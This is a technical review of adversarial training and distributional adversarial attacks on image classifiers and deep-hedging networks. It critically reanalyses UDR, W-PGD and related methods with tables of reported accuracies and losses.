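Bui and colleagues describe UDR-PGD's improvement on the two CIFAR datasets as "over 3%" against all attacks. Only the gain under PGD on CIFAR-100 (41.7% to 45.1%) exceeds 3 percentage points.

UDR-TRADES's gain of 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to eight of the 1,000 test images. If two models disagree on 100 of the images, chance in which images were chosen shifts the gap by about ten images. On CIFAR-10, then, only UDR-PGD's gain of 2.3 points is clearly larger than this noise. Variation between training runs would add to the noise, but the paper gives no figures for it. Still, UDR does better in all nine AutoAttack comparisons in the table, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

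The CIFAR-100 gains for MART depended on the small budget. When Bui and colleagues retrained everything at 8/255, UDR-PGD still led PGD training by 3.7 points under PGD attack, but UDR-TRADES led TRADES by only 0.5, and UDR-MART's lead over MART was 0.3, down from 2.2 at the smaller budget. They suggest that MART itself works poorly when the budget changes.

### A larger network, and RobustBench

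Bui and colleagues also trained a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on all 10,000 test images. They added a fourth method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts both the model's parameters and its inputs in directions that raise the loss.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.93% | 52.12% |
| UDR-PGD | 84.60% | 52.98% |
| TRADES | 85.70% | 53.82% |
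| UDR-TRADES | 84.93% | 54.45% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 53.91% |
| UDR-AWP | 85.51% | 54.40% |

The gains shrink to between 0.5 and 0.9 points. UDR-TRADES had gained 3.6 points of clean accuracy on the ResNet-18, but here it loses 0.8.

Training settings matter far more than UDR does. RobustBench lists 44.04% for PGD training on the same architecture, while Bui and colleagues got 52.12% with a later recipe for learning rates and other details. That eight-point difference is more than nine times what UDR added.

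Bui and colleagues report that UDR-TRADES and UDR-AWP beat four RobustBench entries that used the same architecture and no extra data and scored between 52.86% and 53.51%. They acknowledge in a footnote that the leaderboard listed 56.17% for a version of AWP built on TRADES, 1.7 points above their best result, but say without explanation that this figure "might not be used as a reference". Their own AWP models use PGD training, so the paper lacks the obvious experiment of applying UDR to the TRADES version of AWP.

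The top RobustBench entry now scores about 19 points higher than UDR-TRADES, using a larger network and extra synthetic data. Among small networks the gap is slight. UDR-TRADES reaches 49.9% with a ResNet-18, and the 2026 fast training method reaches 50.45%. Bui and colleagues used no synthetic images, so their experiments can't show whether a half-point gain from UDR would survive with so much more data.

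### C&W and transfer attacks

The most striking gains on the larger network came from the C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

| Training method | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40.85% | 25.90% | 12.95% |
| UDR-PGD | 47.31% | 31.58% | 16.57% |
| TRADES | 47.65% | 34.30% | 21.03% |
| UDR-TRADES | 49.14% | 36.33% | 23.28% |
| AWP | 49.91% | 34.31% | 18.97% |
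| UDR-AWP | 54.44% | 39.86% | 23.61% |

C&W has no ball. It looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,m(x+\delta),$$

where $m$ is the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the highest rival logit, or zero once the model gets the image wrong. Dividing by $c$ turns this into a penalised search like WRM's, with a price of $1/c$ per unit of squared distance for every image. Of all the tests in the paper, this is the nearest to a distributional attack. But it fixes the price, not the budget, and Bui and colleagues don't report how far the images moved.

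A fixed $c$ also makes the result depend on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit halves $m$ without changing any of the model's decisions. The attack then gains half as much from causing an error, for the same distance penalty, so it leaves more images correctly classified. A model with smaller logits can therefore look more robust even if its images are no further from the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's original attack largely avoids this problem by searching over $c$ for each image. Some of the five-point gain may be real robustness to Euclidean perturbations, which AutoAttack's $\ell_\infty$ test would not detect, but the table can't separate this from the effect of a change in the logits.

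The transfer tests are easier to interpret. Bui and colleagues ran PGD against one model and then tested another on the resulting images. UDR models did better in all twelve pairings, with average gains of 2.0 points for PGD training, 1.8 for TRADES and 1.0 for MART. A model sometimes resists PGD only because its gradients are useless to an attacker, but images made on a different model don't depend on those gradients, so uninformative gradients probably don't explain UDR's advantage here.

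### Attacks beyond the training budget

On MNIST, UDR's advantage becomes enormous once the attack exceeds the training budget of 0.3. These are the accuracies under PGD, with one column for each training method:

| Attack budget | PGD | UDR-PGD | TRADES | UDR-TRADES | MART | UDR-MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| 0.325 | 67.8% | 92.9% | 85.2% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 95.0% |
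| 0.35 | 21.1% | 90.1% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.375 | 6.8% | 79.2% | 5.8% | 95.1% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 22.3% | 0.6% | 94.5% | 0.2% | 88.8% |
| 0.425 | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% |

Bui and colleagues present this as evidence that UDR generalises better, but MNIST is a peculiar dataset because most pixels in its images are nearly black or nearly white. An attack of size 0.375 can raise a black pixel only to 0.375 and lower a white one only to 0.625, so a network that in effect rounds each pixel at 0.5 can still classify the digit correctly. Training at 0.3 doesn't require a network to withstand changes much larger than 0.3, which probably explains why the three standard methods collapse just past that point.

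UDR's training attack on MNIST very likely changed some pixels by more than 0.3, because the pull towards the original image acts on only one pixel per step. In the published pseudocode, a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign starts at a random offset between −0.3 and 0.3 and then moves 0.4 over the 40 steps. Before the final clipping, two-thirds of such pixels would end up more than 0.3 from their original values. Bui and colleagues give no perturbation sizes for MNIST and did not try PGD training at 0.35 or 0.4. Without that comparison, the table may show only that training on larger perturbations protects against larger perturbations.

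The tests at the larger budgets also used only PGD. At 0.3, UDR-TRADES had 96.9% accuracy under PGD but 92.2% under AutoAttack, so the 88.5% reported at 0.425 is probably too high.

Their two-dimensional example with three clusters has the same weakness. After training with a budget of 1, UDR-PGD scored 82.6% and PGD training scored 74.5% under a PGD attack with a budget of 2. But $\lambda$ fell to zero in this example, so UDR's 20 steps of 0.1 could move a point 2 units along each axis, in addition to its random starting offset, while PGD training moved points no further than 1.

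CIFAR-10 shows no such sudden drop. UDR-PGD is 2.9 points more accurate than PGD training at 8/255 and 3.5 points more accurate at 20/255, where both models classify fewer than one image in ten correctly.

### How far UDR moved the pixels

For CIFAR-10, Bui and colleagues measured the perturbations that PGD and UDR-PGD produced.

| Attack | Mean change per pixel | Mean largest change | Pixels within $0.9\epsilon$ | Within $\epsilon$ | Within $1.1\epsilon$ |
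|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0270 | 0.031 | 19.7% | 100% | 100% |
| UDR-PGD, start of training | 0.0278 | 0.031 | 18.9% | 100% | 100% |
| UDR-PGD, after 200 epochs | 0.0301 | 0.034 | 19.5% | 22.1% | 100% |

At the start, the two attacks are nearly the same size. By the end, 77.9% of UDR's pixel changes exceed $\epsilon$, though none exceeds $1.1\epsilon$. The largest change in a typical image grows from 8 brightness levels to about 8.7.

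An exact distributional attack would divide the budget unevenly, moving some images far and others not at all. The measurements show almost no sign of this. No pixel moved further than $1.1\epsilon$, or 0.0345, and the largest change in each image averaged 0.034. Even allowing for rounding, images fell short of the limit by only about 3% on average. On this dataset, UDR gave nearly every image the same limit, as PGD does, but a slightly larger one.

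This weakens the main theoretical argument for UDR. If the benefit came from moving budget to the images where it does the most damage, the perturbations should differ in size. A shared $\lambda$ could still help by setting a good common limit, but that is a much weaker kind of global information.

The sizes also conflict with the report that $\lambda$ settles at zero. When the largest change is 0.034, the softened cost is about 0.2, more than six times the budget, so the update rule should still have been raising $\lambda$ at the end of training. The update uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which exceeds $\epsilon$ even though the mean change per pixel is below it.

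### PGD training with a slightly larger budget

Bui and colleagues say the soft limit helps the attack "reach a better local optimum" of the loss. A larger ball would also let the attack reach a higher loss, so they retrained PGD models with larger budgets and tested them all at the same six budgets from 8/255 to 20/255.

| Training | Training $\epsilon$ | Accuracy at 8/255 | Average gain over six test budgets |
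|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.031 | 46.0% | |
| PGD | 0.034 | 46.7% | 0.75 points |
| PGD | 0.037 | 44.9% | −0.07 points |
| UDR-PGD | 0.031 | 48.9% | 3.08 points |

The PGD model at 0.034 is the fair comparison for UDR's final perturbations, and it recovers about a quarter of the gain. Taken at face value, this result means the larger budget can't explain all of the gain.

The budgets in the table rise by less than one brightness level at a time, yet accuracy goes up by 0.7 points and then down by 1.8. Differences between training runs could easily cause changes like these, and could also explain part of UDR's lead.

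Bui and colleagues also tried PGD training with a budget of 16/255 throughout, one that rose from 8/255 to 16/255 during training, and one that fell from 16/255 to 8/255. None of these matched UDR. But UDR's own limit rose only from 8/255 to about 8.7/255, so a schedule that doubles the budget is a poor imitation of it. Bui and colleagues did not test PGD with a budget that grows by a tenth.

### A rerun with three seeds

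In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a new method on UDR and ran UDR and PGD training as baselines. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which makes these results more reliable than the original ones. UDR took about 12% longer per epoch than PGD training.

The first table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with both methods training at 8/255.

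| Test | PGD training | UDR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.80% | 83.87% |
| AutoAttack at 4/255 | 65.18% | 64.92% |
| AutoAttack at 6/255 | 53.30% | 53.80% |
| AutoAttack at 8/255 | 41.62% | 42.81% |

UDR still helps at 8/255, but the gain is 1.2 points, compared with the 2.3 that Bui and colleagues found. The gain shrinks to 0.5 points at 6/255 and becomes a small loss at 4/255 and on clean images. Training on slightly larger perturbations would produce this same pattern.

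Robustness also depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained models are often most robust on test images soon after the learning rate first drops, then become less robust. Liu and colleagues recorded both the peak and the final accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Dataset and network | PGD training, peak | UDR, peak | PGD training, final | UDR, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52.91% | 53.23% | 45.16% | 46.60% |
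| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 55.64% | 55.82% | 48.81% | 49.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 29.37% | 29.35% | 21.87% | 22.07% |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, UDR leads plain PGD training by 1.4 points at the end of training but by only 0.3 at the peak, about the same as the variation between seeds. Most of its final advantage comes from deteriorating a little less after the peak. Stopping plain PGD training at its peak gains nearly eight points, and UDR then adds almost nothing. UDR's lead at the peak grows to about 0.9 points when the training and test budgets are both 10/255 or 12/255. With TRADES, UDR adds only 0.1 points both at the peak and at the end.

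These runs also allow a better test of the larger-budget explanation, because Liu and colleagues trained PGD models at 10/255 and 12/255 and attacked them at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 84.80% | 41.62% |
| UDR at 8/255 | 83.87% | 42.81% |
| PGD at 10/255 | 82.32% | 43.17% |
| UDR at 10/255 | 81.49% | 43.85% |
| PGD at 12/255 | 79.55% | 44.48% |

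PGD training at 10/255 is more robust than UDR at 8/255, though less accurate on clean images. If UDR's perturbations again exceeded the budget by a tenth, they reached 8.8 levels. Interpolating linearly between the PGD results at 8 and 10 levels gives 83.8% clean accuracy and 42.2% under AutoAttack at 8.8, compared with UDR's 83.9% and 42.8%. The larger budget would then account for all of UDR's loss of clean accuracy and about half of its gain in robustness.

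The same calculation for UDR at 10/255, compared with PGD training at 11/255, predicts 80.9% clean accuracy and 43.8% under AutoAttack. UDR got 81.5% and 43.9%. Here the larger budget explains the whole gain in robustness, although UDR's clean accuracy is about half a point higher than predicted.

The estimates depend on the assumption about perturbation sizes, which Liu and colleagues did not report. They are still better evidence than a comparison of single runs. UDR seems to offer a slightly better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than a larger PGD budget does, by about half a point. This advantage may disappear if training stops at the best point.

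### The missing test of a learned λ

It is unclear whether the remaining half a point is due to $\lambda$, because neither Bui and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare UDR with a version that differs only in keeping $\lambda$ fixed.

The experiment would take little work. In the one-pixel calculation for the soft ball, $\lambda=0.4$ holds a pixel at 8 brightness levels, so a fixed value slightly below 0.4 should reproduce the measured limit of about 8.7. If a model trained that way matched UDR, the soft pull would explain the gain and adapting $\lambda$ would be unnecessary. If it fell short, that would be the first direct evidence that adapting $\lambda$ helps.

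Very small values of the temperature $\tau$, which bring the attack close to PGD, hardly improved robustness. At $\tau=1$, where images could share the budget fully, clean accuracy fell to 68.7%, almost 18 points below UDR-PGD's result at the usual setting. The weaker pull at $\tau=1$ also lets every perturbation grow, so the drop doesn't show that sharing itself is harmful. Still, these results mean that UDR works best close to the hard cut-off, where images can share very little.

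*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) describes UDR as relaxing the hard $\epsilon$-ball to a soft penalty. This explanation of what changed on CIFAR-10 fits the evidence better than "global information" does.

### Pointwise tests of a distributional method

Every test described here except C&W gives each image the same fixed limit. These tests are reasonable for comparing UDR with PGD training, but they measure resistance to a weaker attacker than the one in UDR's theory. A UDR model might do much better than a PGD-trained one against an attacker who can share a budget across images, and none of these results would show it.

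Pointwise and distributional robustness do not necessarily improve together. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* starts with networks that already resist pointwise attacks and fine-tunes them against distributional ones, using a training objective with a separate weight for each. The near-equal perturbations in UDR's CIFAR-10 training give little reason to expect a large distributional advantage, but only a test using an attack with a shared budget can show whether there is one.

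## Attacks that pool information without solving the dual

In 2023 Bai and colleagues built an attack with a shared budget and ran it against dozens of models on RobustBench. They point out that earlier papers used distributional attacks to motivate their training methods but tested the trained models with pointwise attacks. Their attack decides how far to move each image by comparing the steepness of the loss at that image with its steepness across the rest of the sample, without searching for the dual variable $\lambda$.

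### A first-order rule for dividing the budget

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the highest average loss that an attacker can cause within a Wasserstein budget $\epsilon$. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, but its slope at zero has a formula. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of image $i$'s input gradient, which is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance. Under $\ell_\infty$ distance, $g_i$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, as in FGSM. Adapting a 2021 theorem by Bartl and colleagues, Bai and colleagues show that for a Lipschitz loss and $p>1$,

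$$V(\epsilon)=V(0)+\epsilon\,\Upsilon+o(\epsilon),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The term $o(\epsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible beside $\epsilon$ as the budget shrinks.

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear. Moving image $i$ a distance $t_i$ in its steepest direction then raises its loss by $g_it_i$, so the attacker wants to maximise $\frac1n\sum_i g_it_i$ while keeping $\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p$ at or below $\epsilon^p$. Hölder's inequality limits the gain to $\epsilon\Upsilon$, and the attacker reaches that limit by choosing

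$$t_i=\epsilon\,\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

At $p=2$ the exponent is 1 and $\Upsilon$ is the root-mean-square gradient norm, so each image moves in proportion to its own gradient norm. If three images have gradient norms 1, 2 and 2, then $\Upsilon=\sqrt{9/3}\approx1.732$, and the images move $0.577\epsilon$, $1.155\epsilon$ and $1.155\epsilon$. The average loss rises by $1.732\epsilon$, compared with $1.667\epsilon$ if every image moves by $\epsilon$.

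The advantage grows when the gradient norms differ more. If the third norm is 10 instead of 2, $\Upsilon$ rises to 5.916 and the moves become 0.169, 0.338 and 1.690. The loss rises by $5.916\epsilon$, compared with $4.333\epsilon$ for equal moves. The first image moves in the same direction as before but less than a third as far, although nothing about it has changed.

Larger values of $p$ make the moves more equal. With norms 1, 2 and 2, the moves are 0.767, 1.084 and 1.084 at $p=3$. At $p=\infty$ the exponent is zero and every image moves by $\epsilon$. Under $\ell_\infty$ distance the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, so the rule becomes FGSM. Repeating it in small steps gives the update used in PGD.

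If the loss is linear and the attacker is penalised $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance, the best attack moves image $i$ by $g_i/(2\lambda)$. This matches the rule at $p=2$ when $\lambda=\Upsilon/(2\epsilon)$. The first-order attack therefore solves a linearised version of the dual, where a formula gives the best $\lambda$ instead of a search. In the regression example with residuals 1 and 7, it gives the same moves as the exact solution, 0.2 and 1.4, but predicts a worst-case loss of 35 when the true value is 36.

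### Repeated steps and the projection

A network's loss is only roughly linear, so Bai and colleagues repeat the rule in small steps, up to 50 in their tests. They call the result W-PGD. Each step computes the gradients of all the images at their current positions, works out $\Upsilon$ from them, and moves image $i$ by

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha\,h_i\Big(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1},$$

where $h_i$ is the steepest direction and $\alpha$ the step size.

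A projection then returns the sample to the Wasserstein ball. Let $d$ be the distance the sample has moved, which is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the perturbation sizes. The projection multiplies every perturbation by $\epsilon/d$, then clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose $\epsilon=1$, $p=2$, and two images have moved 1 and 3. Then $d=\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the projection shortens the perturbations to 0.45 and 1.34. PGD limits each image separately, so it would leave the first perturbation at 1 and shorten the second to 1.

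Strictly, $d$ should come from the matching between the original and perturbed samples that minimizes the distance. Finding that matching takes too long, so Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own perturbed version. This never underestimates the Wasserstein distance, so the attack stays within budget. At $p=\infty$, the common rescaling does not become PGD's projection, which clips each image separately, so matching PGD exactly requires that projection as well.

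Images share information only through two numbers, $\Upsilon$ and $d$. Both describe the whole sample under the current model, whereas UDR's $\lambda$ comes from earlier batches. W-PGD also uses the sizes of the gradients, which UDR's sign step discards. Like $\lambda$, neither number specifies the direction in which an image should move.

### Why the attack needs a different loss

With cross-entropy, the rule spends much of the budget on images the model already misclassifies. For two classes, the input gradient is $(1-p_y)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. If this difference is equally steep on two images, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the first and 0.05 on the second, the factors are 0.05 and 0.95. At $p=2$ the second image therefore moves 19 times as far. This doesn't weaken a pointwise attack, because one image's allowance can't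 be used on another, but under a shared budget it leaves less for images that the attacker could still turn into errors.

Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR), part of AutoAttack, has the same problem. With the logits sorted as $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}\ge\dots$, it equals

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

The denominator makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits. DLR is negative for a correct prediction and positive for a wrong one, and it can keep rising after the image has crossed the decision boundary. Bai and colleagues' rectified version, ReDLR, replaces every positive value with zero. When the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, both losses are $-0.5$ if the correct class has the 5. If the correct class has the 3, DLR is $0.5$ and ReDLR is 0. With ReDLR, an image that the model already gets wrong therefore has a zero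 gradient and uses none of the budget.

The change has a large effect. The table gives average accuracies for leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, with $p=2$ for the three versions of W-PGD.

| Distance and budget | AutoAttack (pointwise) | W-PGD, cross-entropy | W-PGD, DLR | W-PGD, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| $\ell_2$, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

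The true accuracy under the shared budget cannot be higher than the pointwise figure, so the 61.32% and 79.00% in the first row result from the attack failing and are not evidence that the models are robust. With ReDLR, accuracy falls below the pointwise result by 12.2 points for $\ell_\infty$ and 14.1 points for $\ell_2$.

Even with ReDLR, W-PGD can waste budget by moving an image throughout the attack without ever getting it misclassified. Bai and colleagues reason that an effective attack should perturb images far from the decision boundary more aggressively, but this is right only for images that the attack can get misclassified within its budget. In the knapsack solution for error counts, the attacker perturbs the images nearest the boundary and leaves the most distant ones unchanged.

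### Accuracy under pointwise and distributional attacks

Models that look equally robust under a pointwise attack can differ greatly under a distributional one. Two of the models that Bai and colleagues tested share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. Model A was trained with 100 million synthetic images, and model B with additional data and an augmentation method called CutMix. Their clean accuracies are 88.74% and 92.23%.

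| $\ell_\infty$ budget | A, pointwise | A, distributional | B, pointwise | B, distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 84.76% | 80.48% | 88.02% | 81.21% |
| 4/255 | 80.08% | 73.27% | 82.76% | 70.39% |
| 8/255 | 66.11% | 59.34% | 66.58% | 47.97% |

At 8/255, A and B are within half a point of each other under the pointwise attack but more than 11 points apart under the distributional one. Under the pointwise attack, B loses 16.2 points between 4/255 and 8/255 and A loses 14.0, so B probably has more images just beyond the 8/255 limit. A distributional attacker can reach those images with budget saved on others, which may explain the larger gap.

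The drop also varies widely across the other models. One falls from 51.56% to 29.66% at 8/255, and another only from 43.93% to 37.86%. Models trained for $\ell_2$ robustness also lose accuracy. A WideResNet-70-16, which best resists the pointwise attack at a budget of 1/2, scores 84.97% under that attack and 70.09% under the distributional one. Bai and colleagues found similar drops on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. All the distributional figures are upper limits on the true accuracy, since a better attack might lower them.

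They also checked W-PGD against a case with a known answer. They ran the C&W attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that a model classified correctly, and it found an adversarial example for every one. The images moved a root-mean-square distance of 0.000711, or about a fifth of one brightness level, so an attacker with this budget at $p=2$ can make the model misclassify all 1,000. Given the same budget, W-PGD with ReDLR caused 934 errors. It took about 50 minutes and C&W about 4.5 hours, but the two ran on different graphics cards, so the times are only roughly comparable. Such a small budget was enough only because the model was fragile, and W-PGD might miss a different share of the errors on a robust one.

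### Estimating accuracy from the slope

The slope $\Upsilon$ also gives a quick estimate of robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly, with an average loss of 0.2 on those and 2.2 on the rest. If each new error adds the difference, 2, to the loss of one image, then an attack that raises the average loss by 0.3 can create errors on at most 15% of the images. Accuracy stays at or above 75%. In general, with $W$ for the average loss on misclassified images,

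$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}\;\ge\;\frac{W-V(0)-\epsilon\Upsilon}{W-V(0)}$$

up to an error that vanishes faster than $\epsilon$. For 100 images and a WideResNet-70-16, computing this bound and a matching upper bound takes 1.46 seconds, whereas AutoAttack takes 2,369.

The weak point is the assumption that newly misclassified images have the same loss as those already misclassified. An image pushed just over the boundary between two classes has a cross-entropy of about 0.69, only about 0.5 more than its original 0.2. A rise of 0.3 in the average loss could then be enough to misclassify about 60% of the images. Bai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attack hardly changes the distribution of images within the correct and incorrect groups. At 8/255, the "lower bound" was higher than the accuracy AutoAttack measured for some models, which Bai and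 colleagues attribute to the loss no longer being close to linear.

### The case against duality

Bai and colleagues' main objection to dual methods is that, in practice, researchers fix $\lambda$. They say the fixed value may be optimal for some budget, but fixing it gives no general way to find the best attack for a chosen budget. Their own rule takes the budget $\epsilon$ as an input.

This is a fair criticism of WRM, but duality does not require a fixed multiplier $\lambda$. When the model and test set are fixed, one can run the attack at a trial $\lambda$, measure the average transport cost, and adjust $\lambda$ until that cost matches the budget. Halving the range of possible values ten times narrows it about a thousandfold. Each round needs a new attack on the whole sample, though for $p=2$ the formula $\lambda=\Upsilon/(2\epsilon)$ gives a sensible first guess.

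The dual also gives an upper bound on the worst-case damage if the search on every image finds its true maximum, whereas W-PGD gives only a lower bound.

The objection is stronger during training, because every model update changes the value of the dual variable that fits the budget. But every update also changes $\Upsilon$, so a first-order method has to track a changing quantity, as UDR does.

### Fine-tuning against distributional attacks

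Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they turned the attack into a training method. Their 2025 follow-up, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, fine-tunes pointwise-robust models for up to 20 epochs on a distributional version of TRADES. It uses ReDLR to generate the adversarial examples but cross-entropy to update the model, because ReDLR has zero gradient on misclassified images and the model could not learn from them.

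Before each batch, the method estimates $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training images. It then computes the same quantity for the batch alone, $\Upsilon_B$, and gives the batch a budget of

$$\epsilon_B=\epsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}.$$

If two equal batches have $\Upsilon_B=3$ and $\Upsilon_B=4$, then $\Upsilon=\sqrt{12.5}\approx3.54$ and their budgets are $0.85\epsilon$ and $1.13\epsilon$. The average squared budget is still $\epsilon^2$. Batches can therefore share one budget, which Staib and Jegelka's method did not allow, and W-PGD further divides each batch's share within the batch.

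The batch-by-batch attack is weaker than one on the whole dataset, by an amount that depends on the model. On one of the models trained with synthetic images, it cut accuracy to 78.19%, close to the 77.21% of the full attack and far below the 90.64% under the pointwise attack. On the original TRADES model, the corresponding figures were 63.99%, 57.56% and 70.61%, so it achieved only half of the extra damage. (These accuracies are well above the test-set results for the same models, presumably because they come from training images.)

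The next table shows test accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Both attacks use 20 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, with $p=2$ for the distributional one.

| Data used for the starting model | Clean | Pointwise | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only (TRADES) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Original images only (2024 model) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
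| Extra photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Distributional accuracy rose for all five models, by an average of 8.6 points for the two trained on the original data and 3.3 points for the other three. The abstract describes the method as "maintaining original levels of pointwise robustness". That holds for the first two models, whose pointwise accuracy rose, but the other three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points. Their earlier training used far more data than the 40,000 original images used for fine-tuning, which may explain both the smaller gains and the losses. The paper suggests that avoiding the losses may require training from scratch on a combined pointwise and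 distributional objective.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from sharing the budget. The experiments include no control in which the same models are fine-tuned for 20 epochs on pointwise attacks, which would show the effect of extra training alone. The improvement in TRADES's pointwise accuracy suggests this effect could be substantial. The table also reports the best of eight configurations for each model. The distributional test uses the same attack and loss as the training, so a model may have learned to resist W-PGD in particular.

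One comparison bears on how up to date the shared number needs to be. For the TRADES model, the latest estimate of $\Upsilon$ gave a distributional accuracy of 50.53%, and a slow moving average gave 45.78%. This is a reason to worry about UDR's $\lambda$, which also changes slowly. But at a higher learning rate the order reversed, with 47.91% for the moving average and 45.20% for the latest estimate. This contradicts the paper's statement that the latest estimate always did better.

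### Distributional attacks on deep hedging

The same rule works outside image classification. A bank that sells an option owes its customer a sum that depends on a future share price, and can limit its risk by trading the share in the meantime. Deep hedging trains a neural network to choose these trades, usually on simulated price paths. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) perturb these paths under one budget for the whole sample. Hedging losses vary by degree, so there are no already misclassified inputs to avoid and the attack needs no equivalent of ReDLR.

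He and colleagues attacked a conventionally trained strategy with W-PGD and with a variant that writes each perturbation as a size times a direction and updates the two separately. They ran the attacks on paths from the Heston model, in which the volatility of the share price varies at random. The loss is an average over the worst outcomes.

| Attack budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
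| W-PGD | 1.928 | 1.964 | 2.437 | 4.515 | 7.541 |
| Separate size and direction | 1.928 | 1.964 | 2.447 | 4.577 | 8.075 |

At the largest budget, the loss more than quadruples. At budgets below 0.1, the attacked paths have almost the same autocorrelation as the originals, so a routine statistical check might not detect the change. The search does not always find the strongest attack. When the attacker could perturb both the price and the volatility, the stronger method reached a loss of only 7.739 at a budget of 0.5, although perturbing the price alone would have caused a loss of 8.075.

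Training on attacked paths helped most when data were scarce. The next table gives average losses on a million fresh paths when training used attacks on both price and volatility.

| Training paths | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 50,000 | 1.977 | 1.971 |
| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 |

With 5,000 paths, the worst ordinary run had a loss of 10.62 and the worst adversarial run had a loss of 3.60. The best training budget fell from 0.5 at 5,000 paths to 0.005 at 100,000. This fits Staib and Jegelka's argument that a Wasserstein budget can cover the gap between a sample and the population, since that gap shrinks as the sample grows. On the simpler Black–Scholes model, where volatility is constant, adversarial training barely helped even with 5,000 paths, reducing the loss from 2.414 to 2.411.

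He and colleagues also tested strategies on the shares of five large American companies from March 2020, when markets fell sharply. They trained the strategies on simulated paths with parameters estimated from the previous 250 trading days. On 300 overlapping 30-day windows, adversarial training lowered the loss for all five companies, most for Microsoft, from 0.327 to 0.189. When the simulator instead drew its parameters from a wide historical range, adversarial training raised the loss slightly for all five, perhaps because the training data already contained more variation than was useful.

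These experiments compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which takes about ten times as much computation. They include no strategy trained on pointwise attacks, so they do not show that sharing the budget helped. A pointwise attack with a well-chosen radius might have regularised the small-sample strategies just as well.

### Images that influence one another's direction

W-PGD passes budget between inputs and leaves each to find its own direction. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, do the reverse. Every image keeps the same $\ell_\infty$ limit as in PGD, but the direction of each step depends on the other images in the batch. For a batch of $M$ images, the step is

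$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla L_i+\frac cM\sum_{j=1}^M\big[K(x_i,x_j)\nabla L_j+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big)\Big).$$

Here $\nabla L_j$ is the input gradient of image $j$, $c$ sets the strength of the interaction, and $\Pi$ is PGD's projection. The kernel $K(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2/h}$ measures similarity, which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for distant ones. The first term in the sum adds the gradients of similar images to each image's own gradient, and the second pushes images apart. With $c=0$ or a batch of one, the method reduces to PGD.

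Zheng and colleagues motivate the step as a way to move the whole sample away from the original data distribution while raising its loss. They model that distribution as proportional to $e^{-L}$. Substituting this into their general formula gives the two interaction terms opposite signs, but the published step adds both. It is therefore safer to treat the step as a heuristic.

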